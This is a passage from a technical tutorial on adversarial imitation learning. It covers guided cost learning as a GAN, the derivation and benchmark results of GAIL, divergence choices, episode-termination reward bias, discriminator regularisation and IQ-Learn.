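This is an ordinary logistic classifier whose log-odds are $R_\theta(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau)$. A neural network computes $R_\theta(\tau)$, the policy is used to compute $q(\tau)$, and $\log Z$ is a single adjustable number, the classifier's bias.

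Learning a normalising constant by classification was already established. In noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, a classifier learns to separate data from artificial noise, and this also yields the constant, as *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) explains. *Flow Contrastive Estimation of Energy-Based Models* (2019) notes that the noise should be close to the data when the data has many dimensions. In the IRL version, the learner's behaviour replaces the noise and becomes more like the expert's as training continues.

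The discriminator minimises $L = -\mathbb{E}_p[\log D_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log(1 - D_\theta)]$. Let $\mu$ be an equal mixture of demonstrations and learner trajectories, and let $m(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2Z}\exp R_\theta(\tau) + \tfrac12 q(\tau)$ be the model's estimate of the mixture's probabilities. Up to a constant, the loss is then

$$L = \log Z - \mathbb{E}_p[R_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log m].$$

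Setting the derivative with respect to $Z$ to zero gives

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{m(\tau)}\right].$$

This is the importance-sampling formula again, with the mixture as the sampler. Training the bias therefore estimates the normalising constant.

For the reward parameters, the derivative is

$$-\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_p[\nabla R_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{\tfrac1Z \exp R_\theta}{m}\,\nabla R_\theta\right].$$

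The fraction reweights the mixture to represent the trajectories the current reward predicts. This gives the usual likelihood gradient, the average over the demonstrations minus the average under the model, estimated from samples as in guided cost learning.

The generator's loss combines two standard choices, $\log(1 - D_\theta)$ and $-\log D_\theta$. Their sum is minus the log-odds, so the loss is

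$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(\tau) - R_\theta(\tau)\big] + \log Z.$$

Since $\log Z$ is fixed while the policy trains, minimising this loss means maximising return plus entropy, as in step 4 of guided cost learning. A GAN with this discriminator therefore performs maximum-entropy IRL, where the discriminator fits the reward and the generator is the sampler.

The sampler still has to follow the reward. If the learner in the three-trajectory task never takes the best trajectory and splits its time between the other two, the ideal discriminator outputs 1 for the best one whatever its reward. If the model wrongly gives that trajectory a return of 1, the classifier makes no error that would correct the return. The bias then settles at a value corresponding to $Z = 11.1$, although the true $Z$ for the wrong returns is 6.4.

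A policy with known probabilities could also learn by behavioural cloning, without a discriminator. Finn, Christiano and colleagues argue that adversarial training can still be better if the policy is too simple to represent all of the expert's behaviour. Suppose a driver passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, but the policy can only represent one steering angle plus noise. Cloning has to give probability to both sides, so it aims between them, at the tree. The adversarial policy maximises a learned reward, which can be low for hitting the tree, so the policy can settle on one side.

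### Requirements and noise

The equivalence requires a policy whose probabilities are easy to compute. Generative adversarial imitation learning uses an ordinary discriminator that doesn't include these probabilities, so its reward stays implicit.

The derivation also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. Finn, Christiano and colleagues note that random transitions change little, because their probabilities appear in both parts of the discriminator and cancel. The discriminator can then be computed in a random environment, but it still fits the trajectory form of the model, which treats lucky outcomes as if the expert had chosen them. Gleave and Toyer therefore consider guided cost learning well-founded only in deterministic environments.

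Text generation satisfies both conditions. A language model computes the probability of each token, or piece of text, and adding a token to the text so far has only one possible result. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the importance weights from guided cost learning to learn rewards for reasoning steps.

The 2016 equivalence paper contained no experiments. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented the method as GAN-GCL and found it ineffective on all but the simplest of four benchmark tasks. They attributed this to the high variance of judging whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product over all its actions, so small errors multiply. If the learner's probability is 5% too low at each of 100 steps, the ratio for the whole trajectory is wrong by a factor of about 170. Errors this large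 can let a few trajectories dominate the average.

A whole trajectory also gives the classifier only one labelled example. Fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps each provide only 50 examples of expert behaviour, which a neural network can easily memorise. Fu and colleagues found that the trajectory classifier overfit and gave the policy a poor training signal, so their own method classifies single state-action pairs instead.

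## Generative adversarial imitation learning

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) classified single state-action pairs a year before Fu and colleagues' method did. IRL produces a reward, and someone who only wants to copy the expert must then run reinforcement learning on that reward to get a policy. Ho and Ermon started from these two steps rather than from sampling or the likelihood of whole trajectories. They worked out which policy the steps produce together, then looked for a way to train it directly.

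### Inverse reinforcement learning with a penalty

Ho and Ermon work with costs, $c(s,a) = -r(s,a)$, so lower is better. They allow every possible cost function, with a separate value for each state-action pair, because a smaller class might exclude the function that explains the expert. Such a large class overfits easily, so they subtract a penalty $\psi(c)$:

$$\max_c\; \Big(\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - H(\pi)\Big) - \mathbb{E}_E[c] - \psi(c).$$

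Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]$ is a policy's expected discounted cost, $\mathbb{E}_E[c]$ is the expert's, and $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy. The objective favours costs under which the expert does well compared with the best alternative. The penalty must be convex, meaning that the penalty on an average of two cost functions is at most the average of their penalties.

Without the penalty, this is the objective of maximum causal entropy IRL. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that it has the same solutions as maximum likelihood when data is unlimited.

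After IRL has found a cost function $\tilde c$, reinforcement learning finds the policy that minimises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde c] - H(\pi)$.

### From costs to occupancy measures

A policy's expected cost is $\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, and each valid occupancy measure corresponds to one policy, so we can search over occupancy measures instead of policies. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the optimisation problem is generally nonconvex over policies but convex over occupancy measures.

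Entropy is *strictly concave* in the occupancy measure, which means that averaging the occupancy measures of two different policies gives a policy with more entropy than the average of theirs. In the two-road town, the driver who always turns off at once and the driver who always stays on the main road both have zero entropy. The equal mixture of their occupancy measures belongs to a driver who turns off with probability one third at the end of every main-road block, and this driver's policy has an entropy of 0.95.

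We can now write the whole problem as a game. One player sets the costs, the other chooses the learner's occupancy measure $d$, and the amount at stake is

$$\bar L(d, c) = \sum_{s,a}\big(d(s,a) - d_E(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a) - H(d) - \psi(c).$$

The cost player wants this number to be high and the learner wants it to be low. In IRL, the cost player moves first. If the learner moves first instead, the cost player sees the differences $x = d - d_E$ and chooses the best costs for them. The amount this earns, leaving out the entropy, is the *convex conjugate* of the penalty:

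$$\psi^*(x) = \max_c\Big\{\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) - \psi(c)\Big\}.$$

The cost player gains by assigning higher costs to whatever the learner does more often than the expert, but a penalty on those costs is subtracted from its gain. The conjugate is the largest possible net gain. Suppose there is a single state-action pair, the learner's occupancy of it exceeds the expert's by 0.3, and the penalty is $c^2/2$. The net gain, $0.3c - c^2/2$, is largest at $c = 0.3$, where it equals 0.045. For a general difference $x$, the largest net gain is $x^2/2$, so penalising squared costs amounts to measuring the squared distance between the two occupancy measures.

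Ho and Ermon's main theorem is that IRL followed by reinforcement learning gives the policy that solves

$$\min_\pi\; \psi^*(d_\pi - d_E) - H(\pi).$$

The proof has four steps:

1. $\bar L$ is convex in $d$ and concave in $c$, so its value is the same whichever player moves first.
2. Let $\tilde c$ be the costs that IRL finds, and let $d_A$ be the occupancy measure that solves the minimisation above. Because the two orders give the same value, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. In particular, $d_A$ is a best response to $\tilde c$.
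3. Reinforcement learning on $\tilde c$ also finds a best response to $\tilde c$, because the other terms of $\bar L$ don't depend on the policy.
4. Entropy is strictly concave, so there is only one best response, and both routes lead to the same policy.

The last step rules out a problem with the classic feature-matching method, whose final weights could favour a policy that didn't match the expert. Reinforcement learning on the final costs, with an entropy bonus, gives the required policy.

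The argument also works without recorded actions, as when the demonstrations are videos. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, make the cost depend on the current and next states and leave out the entropy term. Their version of the theorem determines how often the learner makes each transition, but not which actions it takes. They consider this acceptable because the learner should affect the environment as the expert does.

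### No penalty, and a hard restriction

Without a penalty on the cost function, the cost player can increase the cost of any mismatch between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures without limit. The conjugate is then infinite unless the two measures are equal, so the learner must match the expert exactly. This is the same duality as for matched features, with one feature for every state-action pair and the costs as Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints. Ho and Ermon interpret the repeated reward updates of classic IRL algorithms as *dual ascent*, a standard technique for adjusting such multipliers.

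Exact matching isn't practical with a limited number of demonstrations. In a large environment, the demonstrations contain only a tiny fraction of all state-action pairs, and exact matching would prevent the learner from visiting any of the others.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that even a perfect match with the expert determines the learner's policy only in states the expert visits. This does no harm when the learner acts alone, because it never reaches the other states. But in a game with several players, an opponent can steer play into those states and exploit whatever the learner does there.

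Restricting cost functions to a chosen class is equivalent to a penalty of zero inside the class and infinity outside it. The conjugate is then the largest gap in expected cost between learner and expert under any cost function in the class. If the class contains weighted sums of features whose weight vector has Euclidean norm at most 1, this gap is the distance between feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, it is the gap on the feature where the learner does worst relative to the expert, as in Syed and Schapire's game. Both objectives are special cases of the theorem, apart from the added entropy term.

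These objectives scale to large environments because the learner has to match only a few feature totals. Earlier in 2016, Ho, Gupta and Ermon used them to train neural network policies with hundreds of input dimensions. But if no cost function in the class explains the expert's behaviour, a learner can do at least as well as the expert on every feature and still behave differently.

### The penalty that produces a classifier

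Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that would permit exact imitation without requiring a list of features. They chose

$$\psi_{\text{GA}}(c) = \mathbb{E}_E\big[g(c(s,a))\big], \qquad g(x) = -x - \log(1 - e^x),$$

for costs that are negative everywhere, and an infinite penalty for all others. To find the conjugate, we can look at one state-action pair at a time. The cost player's net gain from that pair is

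$$(d_\pi - d_E)\,c - d_E\big[-c - \log(1 - e^c)\big] = d_\pi\, c + d_E \log(1 - e^c).$$

Since $c$ is negative, $e^c$ lies between 0 and 1. If we call it $D$, then $c = \log D$, and adding up the pairs gives

$$\psi_{\text{GA}}^*(d_\pi - d_E) = \max_D\; \sum_{s,a}\Big[d_\pi \log D + d_E \log(1 - D)\Big].$$

This is the objective of a classifier that distinguishes the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, where $D(s,a)$ is the probability that a pair came from the learner. Choosing costs under this penalty is therefore the same as training a discriminator.

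The best discriminator is $D = d_\pi/(d_\pi + d_E)$. If the occupancies sum to 1 and $m$ is the average of the two occupancy measures, substituting this $D$ gives

$$\sum_{s,a} d_\pi \log\frac{d_\pi}{m} + \sum_{s,a} d_E \log\frac{d_E}{m} - 2\log 2.$$

Ho and Ermon call the two sums together the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, $D_{\text{JS}}$, although the usual definition is half as large. It is zero only when the occupancy measures are equal, and it reaches its maximum of $2\log 2$, or about 1.39, when they have no pairs in common. Dropping the constant and adding an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the entropy gives the GAIL objective:

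$$\min_\pi\; D_{\text{JS}}(d_\pi, d_E) - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The penalty allows any negative cost function but discourages extreme costs on the expert's own pairs. The function $g$ has its minimum of 1.39 at a cost of −0.69, and rises to 4.6 at −0.01 and 5.0 at −5. Because the penalty is an average over the expert's behaviour, it doesn't apply to pairs the expert never visits, so the cost there rises towards its upper limit of zero. Without a penalty, any mismatch, however small, would make the objective infinite. With this penalty, even a complete mismatch adds only 1.39, so the learner can accept a small mismatch in exchange for more entropy.

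This doesn't by itself solve the problem of sparse data. With $\lambda = 0$, the objective is still smallest when the learner exactly reproduces the recorded frequencies. A discriminator with a separate output for every pair would label every unrecorded pair as the learner's with high confidence. In practice the discriminator is a neural network, which tends to give similar outputs for similar pairs, so it can also reward behaviour close to a demonstration.

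Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, similarly note that a quadratic penalty limits the size of the reward but doesn't necessarily make it smooth. They also prove that penalties can reduce the data a learner needs. With a quadratic penalty on the reward and a penalty on the policy, halving the error requires about twice as many demonstrations and training episodes. Earlier guarantees of similar generality, without such penalties, require about four times as many. They measure error on the penalised objective, so their result doesn't guarantee the same improvement in the learner's true return.

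### A choice between two routes

The expert choosing between routes A and B picks A 80% of the time. A learner that picks each route half the time has $D(A) = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) \approx 0.38$ and $D(B) = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) \approx 0.71$. The cost of each route is the logarithm of its discriminator output.

| Learner's share of A | $D(A)$ | $D(B)$ | Cost of A | Cost of B | $D_{\text{JS}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
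| 50% | 0.38 | 0.71 | −0.96 | −0.34 | 0.101 |
| 70% | 0.47 | 0.60 | −0.76 | −0.51 | 0.013 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.54 | 0.20 | −0.61 | −1.61 | 0.055 |

At 50%, A has the lower cost, so the learner should take it more often. But a learner that only minimised the costs in the first row would take A every time. Retraining the discriminator would then make B's cost much lower, and the learner would move back towards B. Small policy steps reduce this oscillation but don't remove it, and Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) show in *C-GAIL* that GAIL's training cannot settle at the intended equilibrium.

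### The training loop

GAIL never solves a complete reinforcement learning problem for a fixed cost function. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Update the discriminator with one gradient step, which raises $\log D$ on the learner's pairs and $\log(1 - D)$ on the expert's.
3. Treat $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost and take one policy step to reduce the total cost.

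For step 3, Ho and Ermon use *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the action probabilities. TRPO bounds the relative entropy between the old and new policies, averaged over the states in the recorded trajectories. This keeps a noisy gradient estimate from ruining the policy in a single update.

The policy update accounts for costs at later time steps as well as the current one. As a result, when the learner has drifted into an unfamiliar state, actions that lead back towards the expert's usual states have a lower total cost, a signal that behavioural cloning lacks.

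When a GAN generates images, the training signal passes back through the discriminator into the generator. In GAIL, the signal can't pass back the same way from states to the actions that led to them, because the environment between them is unknown. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) explains that the policy instead receives a reward for confusing the discriminator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises that reward. GAIL therefore must act in the environment but doesn't need a model of it.

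Papers differ in which class the discriminator labels 1. Ho and Ermon label the learner 1, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues gave that label to the real data. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) labels the expert 1 and uses the reward $-\log(1 - D)$. For the learner that picks each route half the time, $D(A)$ is then 0.62 instead of 0.38, but the reward for A is 0.96 in both conventions. Fu and colleagues also label the expert 1, but their reward is $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which is 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B. Combining the formula from one paper with the labels from another may train the learner to avoid the expert's behaviour.

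### Experiments on nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL in 2016 on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small, classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and the mountain car. The others were Reacher, in which a robot arm moves to a target, and five walking robots. Ho and Ermon trained an expert policy for each task with TRPO on the true cost, then gave the learners only a few demonstrations, each containing about 50 state-action pairs.

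Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with two methods by Ho, Gupta and Ermon, one based on Abbeel and Ng's feature matching and the other on Syed and Schapire's game. All the policies had the same network architecture, and the three methods that act in the environment collected the same amount of experience. The table shows average returns for the walking robots with the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations.

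| Robot | Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | Game | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| | 25 | 3,719 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 | |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| | 25 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,459 | 3,561 | |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| | 25 | 1,599 | 4,368 | 4,688 | 6,832 | |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
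| | 25 | 3,236 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 | |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| | 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 | |

GAIL scored at least 72% on every walking robot with every set of demonstrations, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%. The two methods with linear cost functions did well on Hopper but worse than random actions on Ant, which fits Ho and Ermon's argument that a restricted class of cost functions can fail to describe the expert.

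Each score for the walking robots comes from 50 test trajectories of a single trained policy, so the scores don't show how much results vary between training runs. That variation may be large, since cloning on Walker scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but only 1,264 with 18.

On the classic control problems, GAIL performed close to the expert even with one demonstration. In Ho and Ermon's results, feature matching scored slightly higher than GAIL on the mountain car with three of the four sets of demonstrations, and several methods reached the maximum score on the cart and pole. These results contradict their statement that GAIL always did better than the other methods on these problems.

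Reacher was the clear exception. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11 and GAIL −67, compared with −4 for the expert and −43 for random actions. An entropy weight of $\lambda = 0.001$ raised GAIL's score to −32, still far below cloning. The two methods were almost level with 11 demonstrations, but with 18, cloning was ahead again, scoring −4.8 to GAIL's −8.3. Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight to zero on all the other tasks.

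GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. The learner collected 1.5 million state-action pairs on each classic problem, 10 million on Reacher, 25 million on each of the four simpler walking robots and 75 million on the humanoid. The four Hopper demonstrations contained about 200 pairs. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL used about as much experience as TRPO needed to train the experts from the true cost, and they suggest starting from a cloned policy to reduce the amount. On a physical robot making 50 decisions a second, 75 million steps would take 17 days of continuous operation.

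A later comparison was much less favourable to GAIL. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) gave each method the same tuning budget and tested them on four simulated robots. GAIL scored lower than behavioural cloning on three of them, and on Hopper it scored 13 while cloning scored 1,006. They recommend trying non-adversarial methods first.

Differences between the two studies help explain the gap. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank kept about 50,000 state-action pairs per robot, whereas Ho and Ermon used at most 1,250 for the robots other than the humanoid, and cloning benefits most from extra data. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and replaced GAIL's reward with Fu and colleagues'. On Walker, that algorithm scored 536 when trained on the true reward, while the demonstrations averaged 1,107,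 so some of the failures probably come from the reinforcement learning rather than the imitation objective.

### Whether GAIL infers a reward

In the theorem, IRL produces a cost function, and reinforcement learning on that function recovers the learner's policy. For the two routes, with an entropy weight of 1, the learner that solves the GAIL objective takes A 61% of the time. The final discriminator gives A a cost 0.43 lower than B's, and a soft-optimal learner with this cost difference also takes A 61% of the time.

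Even this is a distorted version of the expert's reward. Maximum likelihood gives a difference of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, from the same 80% frequency, so the GAIL penalty shrinks the difference by more than two thirds. Reducing the entropy weight to 0.001 brings the learner within 0.05 percentage points of the expert, but the two costs then differ by only 0.0014. Dividing this by the entropy weight would recover 1.38 only if the discriminator were accurate enough to measure such a small difference.

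With no entropy bonus, as in most of Ho and Ermon's experiments, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere when the learner matches the expert perfectly. Every action then has a cost of −0.69, so a new learner trained on this cost has no reason to prefer one route to the other. Fu and colleagues give this as the reason GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. The problem isn't specific to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) derives the best reward under a squared penalty. This reward is proportional to $(d_E - d_\pi)/(d_E + d_\pi)$, so it is zero everywhere at a perfect match.

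If training stops earlier, the discriminator does distinguish between actions, but its costs describe how the learner currently differs from the expert. When the learner takes A 95% of the time, B has the lower cost, although the expert prefers A. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that the expert is also not necessarily optimal for these costs. Under the costs for the learner that takes A 50% of the time, always taking A has an average cost of −0.96, while the expert's is −0.83.

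The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes GAIL as giving up on recovering a reward and aiming only to copy the policy. Finn and colleagues likewise describe the policy as the end result, with the discriminator discarded after training. In humanoid robotics, engineers often combine a discriminator's reward for natural movement with a separate reward for the task. *FMP* (2026) points out that this requires retraining the discriminator for every new policy, whereas a motion model trained in advance can serve many tasks.

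A discriminator can contain useful information about the expert even when the learner performs poorly. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tested GAIL on a robotic version of a tabletop game in which players hit a ball with a peg. The learner played badly, but the discriminator's output became steadily less expert-like as distance from the ball increased. The reward used to train the expert included a term for this distance.

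The discriminator in that experiment was right only 55–60% of the time. Accuracy close to chance can therefore mean that the discriminator is too weak to detect the differences, rather than that the learner has matched the expert.

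## Training problems in adversarial imitation and methods that avoid them

GAIL trains the learner to reduce the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its occupancy measure and the expert's. Other divergences between the two penalise different mistakes.

### What each divergence penalises

An *f-divergence* compares two distributions through their ratio, $D_f(p \,\|\, q) = \sum q\, f(p/q)$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$. The family includes relative entropy, also called the KL divergence, in both directions:

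$$\text{forward: } \sum d_E \log\frac{d_E}{d_\pi}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum d_\pi \log\frac{d_\pi}{d_E}.$$

The forward KL divergence is large when the learner misses something the expert does, and the reverse KL divergence is large when the learner does something the expert rarely does.

In the earlier example of a driver passing a tree, suppose the expert goes left on 49% of trips, right on 49%, and hits the tree on 2%. The learner can only choose one steering angle, to which noise is added. It can steer left (98% left, 1% tree, 1% right) or aim between the two sides (30% left, 40% tree, 30% right).

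| Divergence | Commit to the left | Aim between |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| Reverse KL | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Chi-squared, $\sum (d_\pi - d_E)^2/d_E$ | 0.97 | 7.37 |
| Total variation, $\tfrac12\sum \lvert d_\pi - d_E\rvert$ | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

Only reverse KL and chi-squared favour the policy that avoids the tree. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern when experts had several distinct ways of doing a task. Policies trained with reverse KL safely imitated some of those ways, while policies trained with forward KL or Jensen-Shannon often behaved unsafely. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) uses reverse KL for this reason.

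*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) showed that changing the divergence only requires changing the reward computed from the discriminator. Let $\ell = \log(d_E/d_\pi)$, the log-odds of a perfect discriminator. The reward $\ell$ minimises reverse KL and is the one Fu and colleagues use in adversarial IRL (AIRL). The reward $-\ell e^{\ell}$ minimises forward KL, because its average over the learner's visits is exactly minus the forward KL. This holds even though the reward is −1.39 where the expert goes twice as often as the learner and +0.35 where the expert goes half as often.

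On four simulated robots, the direction of the KL divergence made little difference. With four demonstrations of Half-Cheetah, reverse KL scored 8,043, forward KL 7,924 and behavioural cloning −62. Cloning also minimises a forward KL, but only over actions in the expert's states. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore attribute most of the improvement over cloning to matching the states as well. These experts didn't have several distinct styles, so the experiment couldn't test the problem with the tree.

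The Wasserstein-1 distance, which is not an f-divergence, measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the table, neighbouring options are taken as one unit apart. If a robot hand always stops a centimetre from the expert's positions, the two share no states and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only a centimetre. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, relate such distances to restrictions on the reward. Limiting the reward's size gives total variation, limiting how fast it changes gives Wasserstein-1, and penalising its square gives chi-squared. They found Wasserstein-1 harder to stabilise in complex environments and reported only chi-squared results for those environments.

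### A hidden reward for long or short episodes

Most reinforcement learning code assigns zero value to everything after an episode ends. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov and colleagues show that this convention can lead an agent to prolong or end episodes regardless of what the demonstrations show. Let $D$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. An agent rewarded with $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, forfeits future reward when an episode ends, while an agent rewarded with $\log D$, which is never positive, avoids future penalties.

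In their example, a robot starts in room 1, and the expert moves to room 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes to room 2, back to room 1, to room 2 again and then to the goal. The move from room 1 to room 2 makes up half of the steps in both trajectories, so $D = 1/2$ and the reward $-\log(1-D)$ is 0.69. The move to the goal is half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, so $D = 2/3$ and the reward is 1.10. The expert never goes back to room 1, so the reward for that move is zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the learner's return is 2.44, higher than the expert's 1.78.

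The reward $\log D$ has the opposite bias. It is never positive, so a walking robot whose episode ends when it falls can get a higher return by falling early. If $D = 1/2$ at every step, the reward is about −0.69 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking for 1,000 steps has a return of about −69, while falling after ten has a return of about −6.6. Even if the discriminator gives the fall a $D$ of 0.01, that lowers the return by less than 5. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but it is mostly negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so it can also teach the learner to end episodes early.

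The bias can also make a method look better than it is. When the discriminator was fixed at 0.5 everywhere, so that it gave no information about the expert, a Hopper robot trained with the positive reward still scored about 1,000. That was a third of the expert's score and more than behavioral cloning achieved.

The remedy is to add an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator learns its reward $r(s_{\text{abs}})$ from the expert's and learner's records like any other. The return from the last real step becomes

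$$r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r(s_{\text{abs}})}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the room example, suppose the absorbing state also has $D = 1/2$. The expert reaches it two steps sooner, which raises the expert's return to 69.7, compared with 69.0 for the detour. Kostrikov and colleagues tested the remedy on a simulated arm that had to reach a block quickly, using 600 human demonstrations. The positive reward failed completely without the absorbing state, but their full method learned the task quickly.

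### Discriminators that win too early or use the wrong cue

An untrained learner behaves so unlike the expert that a flexible discriminator can soon tell them apart almost perfectly. If the discriminator assigns one poor action a $D$ of 0.001 and a better one 0.002, the rewards $-\log(1-D)$ differ by only 0.001, so the learner gets almost no signal about which action is better. AIRL's rewards for the same two actions differ by 0.69, but this helps only if the discriminator has estimated such small probabilities accurately.

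The usual remedy is to regularise the discriminator. A gradient penalty discourages its output from changing sharply between similar inputs, and spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can amplify a difference. Orsini and colleagues compared these with other methods in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, the largest study of such design choices. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten combinations of task and demonstration source, using five walking robots and three tasks for a five-fingered hand. They first varied 57 settings at random, then dropped the clearly poor options and trained over 250,000 more agents.

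Spectral normalisation did best overall. Gradient penalties were close behind, but so were dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques from supervised learning. Regularisation was hardly necessary for the four easiest robots. Without regularisation, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the reinforcement learning algorithm's, so slowing the discriminator down may itself regularise it.

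Rescaling the observations often changed performance more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm did, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The absorbing state was crucial when episodes could vary in length, and adding it removed the always-positive reward's advantage on those tasks. The forward-KL reward did much worse than the others, perhaps because its exponential term can become very large.

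A discriminator can also distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrations by a difference unrelated to the task. If the demonstrations were filmed in the afternoon and the robot practises in the morning, the discriminator can tell them apart by the light alone. The robot then gets a low reward however well it performs.

Orsini and colleagues' human demonstrations may contain a cue of this kind. People opening a door or hammering a nail stopped when they judged the task finished, but the learner always had to continue for 200 steps. It therefore had to make similar movements at a different speed, which could make its actions recognisable. Hiding the actions from the discriminator improved results with human demonstrations but worsened them on most tasks with artificial ones.

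Smaller discriminators, stronger regularisation and the reward $-\log(1-D)$ also worked better with human demonstrations, whereas AIRL's reward did best with artificial ones. Orsini and colleagues suspect that $-\log(1-D)$ did better on human data because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded, which limits the penalty for a mismatch the learner cannot avoid. They conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, although only two tasks had human data and some of the hammering demonstrations were probably failures. They also scored every setting with the true reward, which isn't possible with demonstrations alone.

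### Reusing experience

GAIL needs many environment steps partly because each update uses only fresh trajectories. Kostrikov and colleagues' method stores every transition in a *replay buffer* and trains both the policy and the discriminator from it. The discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies rather than the current policy alone. Importance weights could in principle correct for this difference, but they require probabilities that are hard to estimate, and the method worked well without them. On average, it needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL.

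Orsini and colleagues confirmed that algorithms that reuse old data need far fewer steps, and found that keeping all the old data was usually best. Ho and Ermon had suggested saving steps by starting from a cloned policy, but this helped very little on most tasks. The untrained discriminator and value network quickly spoiled the cloned policy.

### Replacing the reward with Q-values

Garg and colleagues remove the game between reward and policy by changing what the algorithm learns. For a soft-optimal policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one $Q$ function, so we can search over $Q$ and compute the reward from it:

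$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

Here $V$ is again the log-sum-exp of the $Q$ values, so the best policy for this reward is already known: $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$. The min-max problem therefore becomes a single maximisation. With occupancies that sum to 1 and a squared penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[r(s,a) - \frac{r(s,a)^2}{4\alpha}\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)].$$

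Without the squared term, the values of successive states cancel and leave $\mathbb{E}_E[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$, which is behavioural cloning. The squared term penalizes $Q$ values that imply large rewards along the expert's transitions. This ties each state's value to the next one's, so the objective depends on the environment. The objective is concave in $Q$, so every local maximum is global if $Q$ has a separate entry for each state-action pair. In continuous action spaces, computing $V$ exactly is impractical, so the algorithm trains a separate policy to approximate the formula above.

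IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on the simulated humanoid with one demonstration, close to the expert's 5,313. GAIL scored 233 and Discriminator-Actor-Critic scored 381. But Zeng and colleagues reported 3,016 for GAIL on the humanoid, also with one demonstration, so some of this gap comes from how well each team got GAIL to work. IQ-Learn also matched the expert on the Atari game Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout, using 20 demonstrations per game.

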